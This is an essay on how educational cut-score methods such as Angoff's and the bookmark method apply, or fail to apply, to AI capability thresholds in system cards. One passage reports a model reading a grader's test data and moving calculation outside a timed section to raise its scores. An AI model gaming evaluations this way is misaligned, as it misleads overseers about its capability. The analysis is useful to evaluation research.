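# Where educational cut-score methods break down for measuring AI capability

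## How a cut score is set on an educational test

A cut score is the point on a test's score scale at which a decision changes, for example from fail to pass. Schools use cut scores to award diplomas, and licensing boards use them to decide who may practise medicine or fly an aircraft. Standard setting is the procedure a panel of judges follows to arrive at a cut score. Its literature goes back to the 1950s. *Setting Passing Scores*, Cizek's teaching module for measurement specialists, mentions a 1986 catalogue that listed 38 methods.

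Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar question. When they test a model, they need to know how high a result should lead them to demand stronger safeguards. Some have begun to borrow from the educational methods. How much they can borrow depends on the assumptions behind those methods, which are easiest to see by watching a panel at work.

### From a description in words to a number

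In educational testing, "standard" can mean either a performance standard or a cut score. A performance standard describes in words what an examinee at a given level can do. For example, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of school achievement in the United States, describes a "Proficient" fourth-grade reader as one who can draw conclusions from a text and connect it to personal experience. The cut score expresses that description as a number of points. *Setting Cut-Scores* (Ricker, 2006) treats writing the description as policymaking and setting the cut score as putting that policy into operation. The distinction matters because people can agree fully on the description and still choose very different cut scores.

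*A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a guide by Zieky and Perie from the testing organisation ETS, describes the usual steps. Policymakers first state why they need a cut score, and educators write the performance standards. A panel of about 10 to 15 people who know both the subject and the students then proposes a provisional cut score, which the policymakers adopt or change. They may change it for reasons unrelated to the test's content, for instance because they would rather pass a borderline student than fail one.

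The panel's central concept is the borderline examinee, an imagined test taker who only just meets the performance standard. The panel needs this concept rather than a typical good student because the cut score belongs at the point where the weakest candidate who deserves to pass is indistinguishable from the strongest who deserves to fail. In test-centred methods, the judges read the test's items, which are its individual questions or tasks, and estimate how well the borderline examinee would do on each. In examinee-centred methods, the judges sort real people by whether they meet the standard, and an analyst then looks up their scores.

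The best-known test-centred method comes from a footnote in a 1971 book chapter by William Angoff. For every item, each judge estimates the probability that a borderline examinee would answer it correctly. Judges can instead imagine 100 borderline examinees and estimate how many would answer correctly. The cut score is the sum of these probabilities, which is the score a borderline examinee would earn on average.

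Here is the whole calculation for an invented test of five short-answer questions, worth one point each, with three judges:

| Item | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Sum | 3.70 | 3.20 | 2.70 | 3.20 |

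For item 1, the average is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.90. The five averages add up to 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.65 + 0.50 + 0.35 = 3.20, so the cut score is 3.20 points out of 5. Nobody can score 3.20 on this test, and Cizek advises rounding up in such cases, so the lowest passing score is 4. The final cut score doesn't show that the judges disagreed. Based on the totals in the bottom row, Judge C would have passed anyone with three correct answers, while A and B would have required four.

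The three judges' sums have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the standard error of their mean is about 0.3 (0.5 divided by the square root of 3). This estimate is valid only if the judges worked independently. Judges on real panels usually rate the items, discuss their ratings, often look at how real examinees did, and then rate again. Linn (2003) points out in *Performance Standards* that the discussion makes the later ratings depend on one another, so nobody can work out from the final round how much of the result is due to the choice of judges.

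Discussion brings judges' cut scores closer together. Cizek gives the ratings of 13 judges on 10 items over two rounds. The judges' individual cut scores ranged from 57% to 82% correct in the first round and from 63% to 79% in the second, while the panel's average rose only from 72.6% to 73.8%. Ricker worries that agreement produced by discussion and data may no longer reflect what the judges themselves expect of examinees. There is also some doubt about whether judges can keep a borderline examinee in mind at all. Partly for this reason, a National Academy of Education panel concluded in 1993 that the Angoff procedure used for the national assessment was "fundamentally flawed", though several well-regarded specialists defended the procedure.

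Two other test-centred methods matter for the dispute below. Leo Nedelsky's 1954 method works only for multiple-choice items. Judges cross out the wrong answers that a borderline examinee would recognise as wrong and assume the examinee guesses blindly among the rest, so an item with three answers left contributes 1/3 of a point. In Robert Ebel's 1972 method, judges sort the items by difficulty and relevance, then estimate a percentage correct for each group.

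### Item response theory, the bookmark and contrasting groups

Angoff's method needs no data about how hard the items really are. Other methods do, and they usually get it from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate examinees' ability and items' difficulty jointly from who solved what. A common version is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a given examinee answers a given item correctly, θ (theta) is the examinee's ability, and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply P rises as θ passes b. The expression exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

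When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and P is 0.5. With a = 1, an examinee one unit above the item's difficulty has a 0.73 chance of success, and an examinee one unit below it has a 0.27 chance. With a = 2, these chances become 0.88 and 0.12. Some versions multiply a by a constant of 1.7 or add a term for lucky guesses. Analysts can't observe θ or b directly, so they estimate them by finding the values that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers. The zero point of the scale is a convention, and analysts often set it at the average ability of the group that took the test.

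The bookmark method uses IRT. *Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004) describes it in detail. Judges receive a booklet with the items ordered from easiest to hardest and place a marker where they think a borderline examinee's chance of success drops below 0.67. The cut score is the ability at which an examinee has a 0.67 chance of success on the item at that boundary. Solving the formula for θ gives b + 0.708/a, so for an item with b = 1 and a = 1 the cut score is about 1.71. If the organisers had asked for a 0.50 chance and the marker had stayed in the same place, the cut score would have been 1.00. Researchers have argued for both 0.67 and 0.50.

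The contrasting-groups method is examinee-centred. People who know the examinees' work, but not their scores, sort them into qualified and unqualified groups. The simplest cut score is the score at which an examinee is equally likely to belong to either group. Zieky and Perie recommend the method wherever trustworthy judgements of examinees are available, and suggest aiming for roughly 100 examinees in each group.

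It also lets the cut score explicitly reflect how bad each kind of error is. If passing an unqualified person is twice as bad as failing a qualified one, the cut score rises to the point where 67% of examinees with that score are qualified. If it is three times as bad, the required share is 75%. In general, if the first error is r times as bad as the second, the required share is r/(r + 1), but r itself can't be determined statistically.

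### Whether the judgement is arbitrary

A panel chooses a cut score rather than discovering one. Early researchers often treated the cut score as a quantity to estimate, like the average height of a population. Zieky and Perie write that even perfectly trained judges with a perfect method would not find a "true" cut score, because there isn't one. Cizek compares standard setting to due process in law and defines it as "the proper following of a prescribed, rational system of rules or procedures" that ends in a number. Once the number is in place, people easily forget that someone chose it. The Bar Examiner's *Standard Setting 101*, a guide for the officials who admit lawyers to practice, repeats the remark that applying a clear standard is a way of deciding without appearing to decide.

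If there is no correct cut score to find, the number chosen may be arbitrary. The educational researcher Gene Glass reviewed six families of methods in *Standards and Criteria* (1976) and judged every resulting cut score "either blatantly arbitrary" or built on arbitrary premises. He published the monograph's argument as an article in 1978.

Part of his case was that questions testing the same narrow skill can differ widely in difficulty. On one reading test, 56% of second-graders correctly picked out the word "firm" from three similar words, while 88% correctly picked out "girl". The difficulty of meeting a rule such as "8 out of 10 correct" therefore depends on which words the test writer chose.

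A comparison of methods was more damaging. Eight judges set a cut score for the same 180-item certification exam by two methods, and arrived at 46% correct with Nedelsky's and 69% with Ebel's. Glass estimated that 63% of candidates would pass under the first cut score and 7% under the second, assuming a bell-shaped distribution of scores around an average of half the items correct. A study of general surgery candidates found an actual difference in the same direction, with 23% failing under Nedelsky's method and 46% under a variant of Ebel's.

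Glass also doubted that "minimal competence" refers to anything. Some successful parents will read below any level named as the minimum a parent needs. He thought weighing the harm done by errors would not solve the problem, because the weights would be arbitrary too. He proposed judging only whether performance rises or falls, but admitted that someone must still decide how large a fall is too large.

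Shepard reviewed the replies in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (1980). Most specialists had adopted James Popham's reply that a cut score is arbitrary in the sense that somebody has to judge, but need not be thoughtless or whimsical. Popham, Ronald Hambleton and Michael Scriven also argued that a flawed standard is better than none. Glass had already heard this argument from Scriven and had written that "nothing may be safer and better than an arbitrary something".

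Shepard accepted Popham's distinction but denied that it refuted Glass, because examinees just above and just below any cut score are practically the same, however careful the panel was. The second reply holds only if people would make pass-fail decisions with or without the test and the benefits of having a standard outweigh the harm of misclassification. Hambleton had explained the gaps between methods by saying that each method defines competence in its own way. Shepard did not accept this as a defence, because a school board that sees the same label on every result cannot tell the definitions apart. Shepard even preferred Angoff's method for its simplicity, because judges who feel they are "pulling the probabilities from thin air" will not mistake the result for scientific precision.

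Popham's distinction seems to answer the charge of caprice, but it doesn't resolve the gap between 46% and 69%, which conscientious judges produced by following the rules. Nichols, Twing and colleagues (2010) later proposed in *Standard-setting methods as measurement processes* that a panel measures the panellists' own picture of a student at the threshold. On that view, a method can be more or less accurate about what the judges have in mind, but the view gives no reason to prefer one panel's picture to another's. More cautiously, Linn counts the spread between methods and between panels as error, which at least makes the uncertainty visible.

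### Capability thresholds and licensing exams

Shepard's first condition, that someone will make the decision anyway, clearly holds for licensing, because a board has to grant or refuse the licence. Linn adds that licensing judges have a definite question to answer about the minimum skill needed to protect the public from incompetent practitioners. By contrast, panels that set "Proficient" levels for a national survey of schools have often had little more to go on than a general wish for high achievement.

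AI developers and regulators are closer to the licensing board. A capability threshold is a level of AI capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or limits on who may use it. The description of that capability, for example that the model could substantially help an untrained person make a biological weapon, corresponds to the performance standard. The test result that counts as reaching that level corresponds to the cut score, and some developers have set numerical values for it. Like a licensing exam, the test protects outsiders more than it serves the test taker. Developers and regulators can also hardly avoid drawing a line, because releasing a model without extra safeguards is itself a decision.

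Whether a cautious cut score is high or low depends on which error is worse. Zieky and Perie give the example of airline pilots, where passing someone who deserves to fail is clearly worse than failing someone who deserves to pass, so the cautious choice is a high cut score. With a capability threshold, the worse mistake is to take a dangerous model for a harmless one. The cautious choice is then a low cut score, because safeguards are triggered by scoring above it.

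Glass thought that licensing boards set their passing scores mostly by supply and demand in the labour market, and Shepard retells a case that fits this view. During a teacher shortage, Georgia introduced a certification exam whose passing score represented the minimum acceptable knowledge for a teacher. To be safe, the examiners then lowered the score by three standard errors of measurement (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score). Too few candidates passed to fill the posts, so officials replaced the standard with one that yielded roughly the number of teachers they wanted. A company has a similar motive to move a capability threshold when its product scores above it.

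### Four assumptions

The methods above rest on four assumptions that cause few problems when people take the test in an examination hall, but all four become questionable when an AI model takes it.

1. There is a population of examinees. Judges can picture a borderline examinee because they have known many examinees, and IRT needs the answers of many people to estimate how hard an item is. Zieky and Perie hold that all cut scores ultimately rest on what people can in fact do: no one would require a three-minute mile in physical education. A distorted population distorts the result. In New Jersey the contrasting-groups method once produced a cut score for eleventh-grade mathematics that every student passed, possibly because the weakest students had already left school and the teachers were sorting only those who remained.

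2. The conditions of testing are fixed. A judge's estimate that a borderline examinee has a 0.65 chance on an item means little unless the judge knows how much time the examinee has, what aids are allowed and how the question appears on the page. Even layout can matter a great deal. Glass cites an assessment in which seventh-graders averaged 86% on addition problems set out vertically and 46% on problems set out horizontally.

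3. Test forms are secure and comparable. A form is one fixed set of items given as a test. Examinees must not have seen the items beforehand, and when a new form is harder or easier than the last, statisticians have to adjust the scores for the difference, which they call equating. Security can be so tight that even the judges may not see the live form, in which case Zieky and Perie suggest that the panel work on a different, equated form.

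4. Each examinee receives one decision. A person sits the exam, gets a score and passes or fails, and the result applies to that person alone. Linn notes that two candidates on either side of the line could easily trade places if they took another form of the test. That is bad luck for one of them and good luck for the other, and the board's decisions about everyone else stand as they were.

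## The numerical lines AI developers have drawn

AI developers describe a new model, and the tests they ran on it, in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview contains many numbers that work like cut scores. They are based on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules whose performance standards are written descriptions of dangerous capabilities. One describes the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background produce known chemical or biological weapons. Another describes the ability to take over AI research from the company's staff, or to speed it up dramatically.

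Anthropic justifies its numbers in four ways:

| Test | Line | Origin of the line | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, two tasks | 0.80 | Fixed score | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Multimodal virology | 0.221 | Average score of human experts | 0.574 |
| Biological sequence design | 75th percentile, then the best, of 57 people | Rank among people | Above the 75th percentile, below the best |
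| Speeding up a small program | 4, 200 and 300 times | Estimated hours of human work (1, 8 and 40) | 399 times |

For none of these lines does the company report a panel of the kind a licensing board would use.

### Fixed scores

Anthropic developed the long-form virology tasks with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two contractors. In these tasks, a model works through many steps with software tools. Anthropic's May 2025 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 treated a score below 0.50 as ruling out the dangerous capability and a score above 0.80 as evidence for it. Scores in between called for further evaluation. By April 2026 only the 0.80 line remained, as a mark of "notable" capability.

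On the first of the two tasks, Sonnet 4, a less capable model released together with Opus 4, scored only 0.55. Five other Claude models scored much nearer the 0.80 line: in order of release, Opus 4 (0.83), Sonnet 4.5 (0.89), Opus 4.5 (0.845), Opus 4.6 (0.79) and Mythos Preview (0.81). Only Opus 4.6 fell below the line, yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, describes it as the company's strongest biology model up to then. If the line had been 0.75, all five would have passed, and at 0.85 only Sonnet 4.5 would have. Anthropic gives no reason for 0.80 in any of the three cards. The difference between 0.79 and 0.81 had no practical effect, because the company described 0.79 as being "at" the threshold and applied strong biological safeguards to both models.

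Anthropic also changed a fixed threshold shortly before a model would have crossed it. In the virology protocol uplift trial, biologists with doctorates write a laboratory protocol with a model's help, and graders count critical failures out of a possible 18. Fewer failures indicate a more capable model. Anthropic originally said that an average below 4.5 failures (25%) would be an important signal. In the Opus 4.6 card, it replaced this threshold with 1.8 failures (10%), citing further analysis and advice from experts. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures. Two months later, biologists working with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which is below the old threshold but well above the new one.

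One argument for the stricter number is that any critical failure would ruin the whole procedure, so a group that averages 4.3 of them has not produced a working protocol. But the same argument would support a line at zero, and it doesn't explain why the company chose 1.8. The revision was also less cautious, because it made it harder for a model to count as dangerous.

Only one of the fixed scores came with an explicit reference to harm. For a 2025 trial on weapons acquisition, Anthropic derived two lines from a threat analysis that compared people helped by a model with people who had only the internet. The risk would stay acceptable if the helped group scored at most 2.8 times as high as the internet-only group, and there would be significant additional risk if it scored at least 5 times as high. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, a ratio of about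 2.5.

With the control group at 25%, a ratio of 5 would have required a score of 125%, so no model could have reached the upper line in that trial. Anthropic offered an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, which a model could have met only if the term meant the helped group's own score rather than the difference between the groups. The lower line was attainable, at 70%. Opus 4 stayed below it, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the dangerous capability and released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution. The examiners in Georgia were similarly cautious when they lowered a passing score by three standard errors, but Anthropic didn't state the size of its margin.

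### Lines taken from human scores

The multimodal virology test consists of multiple-choice questions that combine text and images. Anthropic uses the strictest variant, in which an answer counts only if it includes every correct option and no incorrect one. SecureBio, which created the test, gave it to human experts, who averaged 22.1%. Anthropic set its threshold at that average.

This number has a documented origin, the average score of real people who took the test, but using that average as the threshold needs its own justification. If a medical board set the passing score at the average of practising doctors, roughly half of them would fail, which is why standard setters use the borderline examinee instead. For a dangerous capability, a cautious developer would have even more reason to set the threshold below the expert average, because a mediocre expert can still greatly help a beginner.

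Models soon made the question moot. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the predecessor of Opus 4, had already beaten the experts' average, and in May 2025 Anthropic described the test as saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to be informative. Mythos Preview scored 0.574, which is 2.6 times the expert average. Anthropic has nevertheless kept the test. A June correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 still refers to it as an evaluation for known chemical and biological weapons.

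Anthropic was more hesitant with a set of "creative biology" questions, also from SecureBio. Biologists with doctorates scored 14% on a subset of them in a preliminary trial, and Opus 4.6 scored 60% on the test. Anthropic wrote that it was "unclear where to set the threshold for a 'passing score'", because nobody knew how a score related to the danger. That relationship is also unknown for the multimodal test, where Anthropic did adopt the human average as its threshold.

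For Opus 4, Anthropic had decided that a score on the creative questions similar to the 0.41 of an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, would be weak evidence that the new model was not dangerous. Opus 4 scored 0.45. Anthropic itself pointed out a weakness of such comparisons, which it called a "frog-boiling effect". If each model is only slightly better than the last, every comparison looks reassuring even as scores rise past the level that matters.

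One of the 2025 tests came close to the contrasting-groups method, which is established in education. The test had 33 questions about biological weapons, and three groups of people answered them for comparison: novices with science degrees, people with a degree in the field, and experts with doctorates in it. With enough people in each group, an analyst could have applied the method to the novices and experts. Anthropic instead required a model to match or beat the experts on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17. The company also warned that human grading made the scores unreliable.

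The sequence-design task uses ranks. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies, has given the task to 57 people since 2018, all from the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Participants study a small set of measurements, predict how well other sequences will work, and propose new ones. The sequences are unpublished, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. People had two to three hours, while models were limited to two hours of tool use and a fixed number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

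Anthropic set one line at the 75th percentile of the human scores and another at the best human score. Mythos Preview's average score over eight attempts exceeded the 75th percentile on both prediction and design, and the 90th percentile on prediction. It did not exceed the best human score on either.

With 57 people, about 14 lie above the 75th percentile. If they were a random sample from this job market, the 75th-percentile score could plausibly fall anywhere from the 64th to the 86th percentile of the whole market. The upper line is less stable because it depends on one person. If Dyno had tested 500 people, its best score would probably have been higher, and with 20 people it would probably have been lower. The comparison is also uneven because the model's average has to beat one person's exceptional result. A model that crossed this line would therefore be more reliable than a reader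 might infer from the number.

A model's rank among test takers doesn't measure what it could do in a dangerous project. Anthropic acknowledges this, calling the task a "necessary but insufficient" indicator of the ability to design new biological sequences. It still concluded from the results that Mythos Preview could match top performers on a task of this length and noticeably help teams that do such work.

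### Hours of human work

Anthropic translates some scores on AI research tasks into the time a skilled person would need. In one task, the model must speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation on a chip. Anthropic estimates that a 4-fold speedup represents about 1 hour of human effort, a 200-fold speedup about 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. Experts wrote reference solutions for most tasks in this group, but the company doesn't report having timed anyone achieving these speedups.

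The conversion is useful because it puts very different tasks into a common unit that a manager or regulator can understand, but it is quite uneven. By the company's figures, a person needs seven more hours to get from 4 to 200, and another 32 to get from 200 to 300. A model that reaches 299 is therefore credited with 8 hours of work, while one that reaches 300 is credited with 40. Mythos Preview's 399 is beyond the end of the scale.

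Anthropic actually used a 100-fold speedup as the line for deciding whether the kernel task could rule out a dangerous level of research ability. That speedup has no published equivalent in hours. Opus 4.5 reached a 252-fold speedup. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached only 190-fold, but it reached 427-fold with a different scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and lets it act over many steps).

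The other research tasks have similar lines. The table shows how three models did on them over eleven months.

| Task | Line | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.6 (Feb. 2026) | Mythos Preview (Apr. 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, speedup | 300 times = 40 hours | 73 times | 190 times | 399 times |
| Forecasting, error (lower is better) | 5.3 = 40 hours | 6.15 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Training a small language model, speedup | 4 times = 4–8 hours | 3 times | 34 times | 52 times |
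| Compiler for a new language, hard tests passed | 90% = 40 hours | 9% (average) | 66% | 77% |
| Second suite of research tasks | 0.6 (no hours given) | 0.355 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

On another task, teaching a simulated four-legged robot to move, Opus 4 had one run above the line and both later models were well past it. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had cleared every 4-hour and 8-hour line and two of the three 40-hour lines, missing only the one for the compiler task.

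### When models pass the rule-out tests

Most of these tests are rule-out evaluations, in which a low score counts as evidence that a model is below a capability threshold. For the second research suite, Anthropic reasons that a model that can't do most of the tasks would not meet its expectations of an entry-level researcher, so a score below 0.6 is strong evidence that the model could not replace one. A score above 0.6 removes that evidence but doesn't show that the model could replace a researcher, because it may still lack skills that the suite doesn't test.

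A licensing exam's cut score determines both who passes and who fails, but a rule-out test is conclusive only when a model scores below the line, which shows that it lacks the capability. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic states that passing a rule-out line does not establish the capability. The company also runs rule-in evaluations, harder tests meant to show that a model does have the capability, but even passing one of those is not conclusive. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide after considering all the evidence. The definitions in the earlier Opus 4 card did not include these caveats.

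Suppose a model with the dangerous capability has a 95% chance of passing a rule-out test and a model without it has a 20% chance. A failure then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by 16, because harmless models fail 80% of the time and dangerous ones fail 5% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds by almost 5. If harmless models later improve until they also pass 95% of the time, neither result changes the odds. The test is then useless, but earlier passes were still evidence of danger, and a developer who treats a pass only as the loss of a useful test ignores that evidence.

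Anthropic's research tasks lost their value as evidence in under a year. In May 2025, scores were well below most of the company's lines. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had passed most of them, and Anthropic said it would probably stop reporting the tasks. In April, it included the results for Mythos Preview only for comparison with earlier models, and wrote that the suite "no longer provides evidence" that a model is short of the threshold. Anthropic concluded, mainly from staff experience with the model, that Mythos Preview could not automate AI research, but it held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

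The lines were also inconsistent across capability levels, because Opus 4.6 missed one for a lower level while passing most of those for a higher level. Anthropic had defined the lower level, an earlier checkpoint, as the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person 2 to 8 hours. It measured this partly with hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark. Opus 4.6 solved 21.2 of 45 problems on average, just short of the required half.

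A high score may also need inspection before it counts. In the forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting program on it. In the language-model training task, it moved the calculation outside the timed part of the program. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these evaluations before. It excluded the affected attempts and manually checked the best scores.

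Anthropic has since revised some of the written descriptions as well, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Not all outsiders trust the resulting verdicts. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card for the company's November models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and titled the section on automated research "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

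For biology, the exact position of a line matters less once the safeguards are in place. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two configurations. Fable 5.1, the configuration for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic had already noted in the Mythos Preview card that it may examine a threshold in less detail if the matching safeguards exist. A developer can safely do this only if its safeguards work, and doing so leaves open when the next, stricter set becomes necessary.

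### A capability level from success rates

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025), by the security company Irregular, proposes a more systematic way to turn test results into a single number. The method starts with a set of tasks grouped by difficulty, with several at each level. The evaluator runs every task several times, calculates the percentage of successful attempts at each level and plots the percentages against difficulty. The curve usually starts near 100%, drops across the middle levels and ends near zero. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to a success rate the evaluator chose in advance, for example 10%.

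Published results for Opus 4 show what such a curve looks like. Anthropic tested the model on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system, and rated them with SOLVE, a scale from 0 to 10 that Irregular publishes. These are the totals for the five categories with counts by difficulty:

| Difficulty | SOLVE score | Rough human time | Solved by Opus 4 | Share |
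|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0–3.9 | under 1.5 hours | 23 of 29 | 79% |
| Medium | 4–6.9 | 1.5–4 hours | 5 of 15 | 33% |
| Hard | 7–8.9 | over 4 hours | 3 of 14 | 21% |

If the chosen rate is 50%, Opus 4's level lies between easy and medium. At 25% it lies between medium and hard, and at 10% it lies beyond the hard challenges, the most difficult ones counted here. The bookmark method has the same problem, since its result depends on the choice between 0.67 and 0.50. Anthropic also counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 30 attempts succeeded. Irregular's method uses the share of successful attempts, which would give lower percentages and so a lower capability level. With so few tasks, the success rate may not fall steadily as difficulty rises. In reverse engineering, Opus 4 solved the only hard challenge but neither of the two medium ones.

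The method makes the choice of success rate explicit, and it uses the whole range of difficulty, so it remains useful after models master the easier tasks. But it needs harder tasks whenever models catch up, and someone has to rate the difficulty of each task.

Irregular doesn't treat the capability level alone as a cut score. A separate threat analysis has to establish which abilities an attack requires, and at what level. Usually several combinations of abilities would be enough, and a model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of any one combination. For autonomous attacks on large corporate networks, skill at writing deceptive emails is irrelevant by itself but much more serious in a model that also has a basic ability to exploit weaknesses and move between machines.

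Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no capability threshold for cybersecurity when the company tested Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and the company only monitored the scores. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic states that the policy did not require this.

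## Why AI models are not a population of examinees

An examinee population is the group of people that a test is designed for and that its takers come from, such as the second-year students of a medical school. The panels that set cut scores rarely have to think about it, because a school or licensing board always has one. A developer testing a new AI model has only that model, a few older ones and perhaps some human experts for comparison. How much this matters depends on what a panel uses the population for.

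### What a population does for a panel

In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, a study from the United Arab Emirates, Kassab and colleagues (2026) had ten teachers use Angoff's method to set a cut score for a 120-item exam in basic medical science. The population of examinees was the 73 second-year students who took the exam.

The judges could draw on their experience of the population to picture a borderline student. All ten were teachers who knew this year group and had taught the curriculum for at least two years. They also received a spreadsheet of the students' past grades, so that they would all picture the same sort of borderline student.

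The researchers knew from the 73 students' answers what share got each item right, and they could compare this share with the teachers' estimates.

Finally, the researchers had a population of students, so they could count how many would pass. The teachers' estimates averaged 69.1%, which the researchers lowered to 64.7% to allow for measurement error, and 52 of the 73 students passed. A different method, which starts from the score of the student at the 95th percentile, gave a cut score of 68.2%, and 47 students passed. A school can then ask whether it believes that 21 or 26 of its students are incompetent. Zieky and Perie list this kind of normative information among the issues to consider when setting a cut score.

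AI evaluators have little of the experience that teachers gain from working with many borderline students. The share of models that pass is also hard to interpret, because it depends mostly on when the models are tested, as Claude models showed when they rapidly passed Anthropic's research thresholds.

### The Angoff argument, premise by premise

Angoff's method gets from judges' estimates to a pass-fail decision in five steps:

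1. Some examinees only just meet the performance standard.
2. For each item, there is a definite chance that such an examinee answers it correctly.
3. Judges can estimate this chance.
4. The sum of the chances is the average score of examinees who only just meet the standard.
5. An examinee who scores at least that much meets the standard.

Adding up the chances for each item is arithmetic, so it works for any kind of examinee. The rest of the method depends on facts about the examinees, and AI models fit worst with the assumption that each item has a definite chance of being answered correctly.

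Suppose a test has ten items. Model A always solves items 1 to 5 and never solves items 6 to 10, while model B does the opposite. Both score 5 and only just meet the performance standard. The chance that a borderline model solves item 7 is 0 if the model is A and 1 if it is B. An estimate of 0.5 describes neither model, and it assumes that models like A and B are equally common. If there were three models like B for every model like A, the estimate would be 0.75.

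The cut score for this test is 5 whatever the mix of borderline models. Let w be the share that resemble B, with the rest resembling A. The chance of success is 1 − w on each of the first five items and w on each of the other five, so the sum is 5(1 − w) + 5w = 5. But judges will get this result only if they keep the same mix in mind for every item. A judge who pictures A for the first five items and B for the other five will set a cut score near 10.

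The mix of models affects the cut score once the test changes. Suppose the next version has eight items of the kind A solves and two of the kind B solves. The cut score is now 8(1 − w) + 2w, where w is the share of models that resemble B. This is 5 if the two kinds of model are equally common and 3.5 if three in four resemble B. In both cases A passes with 8 points and B fails with 2, although neither model has changed and both still just meet the standard. A school can find w by looking at its students, but there is no agreed population of AI models in which to measure it.

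Models with uneven abilities also undermine the final step, which is translating a score into a standard. If items 1 to 5 test knowledge of published virology and items 6 to 10 test the ability to rescue a failing experiment, a model that passes only the first five and a model that passes only the last five would both score 5, but they could pose very different dangers. Irregular's method allows for several dangerous combinations of abilities, but each combination can then have its own kind of borderline model.

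### Students are uneven too

One borderline medical student may know biochemistry but struggle with pharmacology, while another is the reverse, and no one thinks this refutes Angoff's method. This is a good reply to the thought experiment, because the method can handle differences among borderline students as long as the mix of their strengths stays roughly the same from year to year, which a fixed curriculum and stable admission rules make likely. The reply fails for AI if models' abilities are much more uneven than students', or if their strengths shift quickly from one generation to the next.

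One way to measure unevenness is to count the pairs of items in which an examinee solves the harder item but misses the easier one. In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, Strugatski and Alexandron (2024) used this count and three related statistics on a chemistry test taken by 931 high-school students and on part of a university entrance exam. They ran three chatbots 20 times each on both tests. In all 24 comparisons, the chatbots departed from the expected order more than the students did. They also differed significantly from one another on most of the statistics.

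This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The order of difficulty came almost entirely from students, so the count partly measures how much the chatbots differ from students. Twenty runs of one chatbot are also more like one student taking the test 20 times than like 20 students. The differences among the chatbots are more relevant, because they suggest that no single profile could represent all borderline models.

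Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, came closer to the thought experiment. They gave 134 models about 5,000 items from eight safety benchmarks, which test, for example, whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers truthfully. In 41 pairs, the two models were so similar in estimated ability that a 40-item test could not distinguish them on any benchmark. Yet the two models' scores differed on a median of 1,052 items, or about 21%.

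Even two students of identical ability will disagree on some items by luck. If each has an 88% chance of answering any item correctly, they will disagree on about 21% of items (2 × 0.88 × 0.12). Much of the disagreement between models, however, comes from stable differences between them. When the researchers collected new answers to 500 items from 16 model services, they could identify 13 of the 14 distinct models behind those services from the pattern of answers alone. These items measured safety behaviour rather than capability, and the study had no students for comparison.

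A decisive test would give the same capability items twice to students and to models. For each group, it would compare how often two examinees with equal scores answer an item differently and how often one examinee answers it differently the second time. If the gap between these two rates is much larger for models, the objection that students are uneven too fails. Until someone runs such a test, there are only scattered signs, such as Claude Opus 4.6's inconsistent results across Anthropic's capability levels.

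### Checking the judges needs many examinees

Even when a definite chance exists, judges may estimate it badly. Across the 120 items, the teachers' average estimates had a correlation of 0.437 with the share of the 73 medical students who answered correctly. The estimates therefore accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in item difficulty (0.437² ≈ 0.19).

Kassab and colleagues also used five language models as judges rather than examinees. The models received the same grades, items and instructions as the teachers. Their estimates correlated at 0.552 with the students' results, and their cut score passed and failed exactly the same students. The researchers did not test whether 0.552 is significantly higher than 0.437, and they warn that similar training may explain why the models agreed with one another. The models did not all represent a borderline student in the same way. DeepSeek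 looked for students with grades near the pass mark, while MedGemma used the difficulty of the items and described no student.

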